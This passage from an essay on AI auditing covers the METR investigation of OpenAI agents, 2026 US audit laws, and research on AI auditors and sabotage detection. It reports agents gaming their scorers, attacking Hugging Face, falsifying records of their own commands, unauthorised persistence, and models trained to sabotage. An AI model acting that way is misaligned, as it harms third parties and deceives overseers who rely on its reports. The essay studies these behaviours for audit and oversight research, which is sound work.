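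The researchers got much better evidence by objecting to what they first received. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When the researchers pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the larger set, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages sent by agents and looked for each one's author among the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the messages.

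This is a good way to test for completeness. The investigation found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and the researchers found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. An auditor of AI agents may therefore have to consider whether the system has tampered with the evidence, even if the company is honest.

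The investigators could not query the internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore reconstruct what the agents did, but could not test whether the model would do it again under other conditions.

They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another failed to make clear that an attacker's deceptive action was malicious. Using GPT-5.6 Sol also created a conflict of interest, and although METR did not catch it lying, they could not rule that out.

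METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI had the right to redact the public report and used it to limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had over 100. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It acknowledges that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Changing who pays the auditor would not remove this pressure, because companies would still control access.

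The investigators' analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own report, published the same day, to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims. No law required their involvement, and Goyal and colleagues add that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. That law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

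### American rules in December 2026

Three states passed laws on third-party AI audits in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of the three.

- **Illinois** requires frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year. The law, SB 315, sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually.
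- **California** passed two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- **Virginia** told a legislative commission to study whether and how to license such organisations. Brown reports that its findings were due by 1 November 2026.

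Only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit. If auditors there mainly check a developer against its own framework, the developer will again set the standard for its own audit.

Who must join California's register depends on how regulators define an audit. A broad definition might require academics and journalists who test a system from outside to register before publishing, while a narrow one could let an unregistered firm sell much the same work under the name "assessment".

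President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

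SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

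The order of these deadlines is odd. A company must choose its auditor a month before it must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess, whereas ISAE 3000 puts the criteria first. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the board committee may also meet before it has any external findings, because the auditors have no deadline.

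Even the auditor's job is unclear. In the September accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Under the December statement, companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean that the auditor does some of the monitoring and then reviews its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. A company could truthfully say it had hired an external auditor whether it commissioned a few weeks of queries, as at the lowest AI Assurance Level, or opened all its models and records to inspection.

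### Do audits change anything?

Birhane and colleagues looked at audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultancies and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted, which is consistent with New York's experience.

However, some audits have been followed by clear changes. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found that they made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The paper named the companies that made them, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three had released new versions within seven months, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error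 rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent for the same group, higher than those of the three updated programs.

That comparison makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs at the time of the first audit, so they might have been improving too. The three named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, so their programs might have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. Still, the auditors had named companies that could fix the fault and used a measure that others could repeat.

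An audit requirement can also change behaviour before anyone publishes a finding. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter reading résumés may be more biased than the software, and the law does not require anyone to measure the recruiter's impact ratio.

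The Hugging Face investigation is harder to judge. It gave the public a much fuller account of the incident, and OpenAI drew on it for its own report. But the agreement excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, so the investigators could not say whether the company had dealt with the causes.

Counting only the audits that led to visible changes could understate what audits achieve. If the software company in the hiring example raises its ratio from 0.70 to 0.85 because it expects an audit, the report will contain no adverse finding and the audit will seem to have changed nothing. Internal audits can also stop a product before launch without outsiders hearing about it. But audits like *Gender Shades* are well known partly because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to what a typical audit achieves. Birhane and colleagues' survey is a better guide, at least for audits that the public can see.

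## What research agenda follows from these definitions?

People who define an audit differently need different research. If the auditor of the hiring model is giving a professional opinion, they need agreed criteria. If they are up against a company that may cheat, they need a way to establish which model is really rejecting applicants. The definitions and formal models lead to five main questions:

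| If an audit is... | Researchers need to find out... |
|---|---|
| A professional opinion | Which criteria and how much evidence justify an opinion on a system whose outputs vary |
| A statistical test | Which properties an auditor can specify exactly, and whether they still hold as the system changes |
| A contest with a possibly dishonest company | What an auditor can verify without trusting the company |
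| A measurement | How often auditors are wrong |
| A means of accountability | What happens after an auditor finds a fault |

### Writing criteria

Brown wants the field to fill the three gaps he finds in ISAE 3000 (criteria, guidance on evidence, and training), and expects the most from work on criteria. That work needs standards writers, researchers who check whether a proposed measure is valid, and lawyers who can turn a statute into requirements an auditor can test. For hiring software, the lawyers might work out what selection ratio a ban on discrimination implies, and the researchers might check whether models that meet that ratio treat applicants acceptably.

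Brown also wants the guidance on evidence to set clearer rules about who does the measuring when it takes deep technical expertise.

Training has begun, but Brown reports that there are still too few criteria to meet demand. A set of criteria for one common use, such as hiring, would be progress if several firms could apply it to the same records and reach the same opinion.

### Specifying properties and watching them

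If an audit is a statistical test, somebody has to state exactly the property it tests. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest learning from environmental and financial law, where regulators have written specifications for particular uses. A safety specification may therefore have to be narrow, with one version for hospitals and another for banks.

They also want auditors to measure the joint risk of a system and the people who use it. A recruiter who often overrules the hiring model could correct its bias or make it worse, and an audit of the model alone would miss either effect.

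Some methods for monitoring deployed systems exist. One is conformal fairness, which Vadlamani and colleagues helped to develop. It audits a model that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. It allows cases to depend on each other, as long as the audit data is exchangeable with earlier data, which roughly means that the order of the cases carries no information. A recession that changed who applied for jobs could break that assumption.

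Vadlamani and colleagues consider an audit successful if its risk estimate guides the next update and the updated model then passes. This is a reasonable aim, but a company could meet it by tuning the model to the test. A stricter standard would require the updated model to pass on applicants the company has never seen.

### Verifying without trust

The top two AI Assurance Levels depend on technology that can expose a lying company. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme of research to develop it, which includes:

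- **Proof of training:** evidence of how a developer used large amounts of computing power.
- **Fingerprinting:** detecting from a model's answers that someone has changed its weights. Researchers have hardly studied whether auditors could detect other changes in this way, such as new hidden instructions or new safety filters.
- **Attacks on the verification itself:** independent teams try to forge evidence, get around the monitoring or build a shadow system.
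- **Formal verification:** mathematical proof that the auditing software has certain properties.

They also want leading companies to begin pilots now and record what fails. The attacks seem especially important, because nobody can know how well a cheating detector works until someone has tried to fool it. A convincing result would be a measured detection rate, for example from 100 attempts by an outside team to swap the hiring model unnoticed.

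The AI system may also be the dishonest party, as in the Hugging Face attack. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out six open problems in making agents auditable and proposes a card of six questions that the developer of any agent system should answer. The last is about what happens when the assumptions behind the logging fail.

### Measuring the auditors

If an audit is a measurement, researchers have to find its errors. Brundage and colleagues propose public assessments of audit quality, published at least quarterly, that would cover whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

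The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier AI company to bring in several outside organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. This would help only if at least two of them examine the same question separately. If one studies cybersecurity and another biological weapons, a difference between their conclusions provides no information about either one's reliability.

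Work on shared sets of known faults is further along. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and their AI investigator, so other researchers can test new auditing tools on the same targets.

Measuring what an audit misses can be as useful as obtaining a high score. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) audits benchmark scores by rewording the questions, since a model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions. When Opoku and Banahene planted this kind of contamination, their method missed a substantial share of its effect. They warn against quoting a clean result as proof that a model is uncontaminated. Most audit reports would be more useful if they included a similar warning and measured how much the audit misses.

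### Following up the findings

Kim and colleagues observe that audits rarely lead to accountability. In their own method, they assume that better processes produce better systems, and they acknowledge that proving this would take long-term studies across sectors.

There will soon be more to study, because frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which evaluates AI models, warns that this access may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for escalating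 serious concerns.

An audit built around a company's claims may miss harms those claims don't cover. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the civil liberties group CDT, warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than people.

Researchers could follow a group of audits for several years and record which faults the audited companies fixed, whether those faults came back, and whether anyone harmed got a remedy. They would also need a comparison group of similar unaudited companies. If the audited companies fixed 60 of 100 known faults within a year and the unaudited companies fixed 50 of 100, the audits would account for about 10 of the 60 repairs.

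### Auditing a chain of systems

Researchers in all five programmes have to decide what to audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviews 58 documents on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes and finds that failures can arise in the connections between the parts of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between two or more AI systems.

Suppose the software company adds a general-purpose language model that summarises each application before the hiring model scores it. The summariser leaves out part-time jobs, whoever held them. The hiring model selects 40 per cent of applicants whose summaries are complete and 10 per cent of those whose summaries are not, whatever their sex. If 40 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men have held part-time jobs, the selection rates are

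women: 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 28 per cent,

men: 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 38.5 per cent.

The ratio is 0.73, so the two models together fall short of the four-fifths rule. Separate audits could still find that each model treats men and women with similar inputs alike.

Few of the audits in the review were designed to catch this. The documents listed 33 qualities to assess, but only three were specific to integration: whether the connected parts are compatible (six documents), whether anything is missing (five), and who has the authority to oversee the result (four). Some documents equated a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system. When an audit involved a general-purpose model, the researchers usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's product separately. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents cited an established standard.

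The review's database searches date from November 2024, so it misses most recent work on agents, but its recommendations still seem sound. It calls for measures aimed at integration faults, which researchers could partly adapt from software engineering, and for studies of how practitioners use such audits at work. It would be a clear advance if an auditor could trace one rejected application through every supplier's system and identify where the decision went wrong.

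### When the auditor is an AI

AI agents already carry out many audits. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in 2025, one model simulates a range of situations for the model under audit, and another judges the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has since handed Petri's development to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

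Other developers also use Petri. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits with a version of it in 16 scenarios, each run 20 times. The auditor can continue for up to 60 turns and can go back to try a different approach. One model's entire score for unauthorised persistence came from a single scenario, so the result depended heavily on the choice of scenarios.

If developers all use the same auditing tool, their results are easier to compare, but they may all miss the same problems. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator summaries of Petri's conversations with the models. It found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries. But it found a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Overall, it did slightly worse with Petri than without. They used an early version of Petri with its standard scenarios,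 and a newer version might do better.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human working with an AI auditor. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. The AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. With access to these transcripts and the AI's reports, a researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours.

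The AI auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but these examples were obscured when it combined thousands of transcripts, many showing milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

Three sabotaging models are too few to establish an auditor's error rate. An auditor that misses a share m of such models has a (1 − m)³ chance of catching all three, which is still 5 per cent when m is 63 per cent. Treutlein and colleagues suggest harder tests, with models that sabotage subtly, hide their intentions or recognise that they are being audited.

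*RECLAIM* (2026) compared an AI auditor with human graders on 396 runs in which agents tried to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. The auditor's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, was 0.82. An auditor could get this score by approving every successful run but being wrong in 30 per cent of its approvals, or by making no wrong approvals but rejecting 30 per cent of the successful runs. Readers need the two error rates separately to know how far they can rely on an approval. Each run had only one human grader, so some of the disagreement between the auditor and the graders may come from human mistakes.

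AI auditors may also favour their own work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3 per cent of its own solutions for shortcuts and 41.9 per cent of other models' solutions. The gap may reflect better solutions rather than leniency, because the other two auditors flagged only 21.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's solutions. The researchers sensibly stopped models from auditing themselves anyway.

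Low cost is a strong argument for using AI auditors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five models audited 50 complex benchmark tasks for under $15 and found defects that several rounds of expert review had missed. But experts still had to check the findings, and the auditors' stated confidence was not calibrated, so findings given 90 per cent confidence were not necessarily right nine times in ten. *CUAAudit* finds that accuracy varies a lot between operating systems, and suggests treating disagreement between AI auditors as a sign that a case is ambiguous or needs more evidence.

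Even a detector that follows its rules correctly can give a misleading picture of what an agent did, according to *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026). An AI auditor can also change between audits. If the hiring model's score improves after the auditor is updated, nobody can tell whether the improvement came from the model or the auditor. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) therefore recommends recording the version of every auditing agent and its instructions, and testing the agents periodically. An AI auditor should come with its miss rate and false-alarm rate for a particular kind of task, measured again after each update.

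### What has to come first

Criteria and error rates depend on each other. Researchers can't plant faults to measure error rates until someone has defined what counts as a fault, and standards writers can't be confident in a criterion until someone has tested the measure behind it. In practice, both groups should probably start with provisional criteria and revise them.

Monitoring depends on verification, because an alarm is useless if the company connects it to a different model. Whether regulators can fairly hold companies accountable depends on the audit's error rates. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 systems, of which 50 are faulty. They catch 40 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 950, or about 48. If a regulator fined every company with a finding, more than half of the fines would be for systems that weren't faulty.

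The programmes also conflict. Researchers who measure auditors want to publish their test cases so others can repeat the work, but auditors who expect cheating need to keep theirs secret. Repeated audits need a stable method, yet Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A mix of fixed and changing tests would ease both problems, though it would have drawbacks.

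Access can conflict with independence. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who see a lot with many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. Brown prefers to keep the assurance profession's existing rules. This is more convincing for report formats and evidence than for payment, given financial auditing's record.

Priorities also depend on the risk. A regulator of hiring software would gain more from applicant records and clear criteria than from secure hardware. Two governments that distrust each other might need secure hardware before they could reach any agreement.

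One experiment could serve several programmes. A regulator could commission 60 versions of a hiring model, half of them with planted faults, and have several firms audit them separately under the same provisional criteria. If a firm caught all 30 faulty versions, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the firm misses fewer than 10 per cent of faults like these. The regulator could also swap a few models halfway through to see whether the auditors noticed. But it would have to follow real audits for years to learn what audited companies do with the findings.
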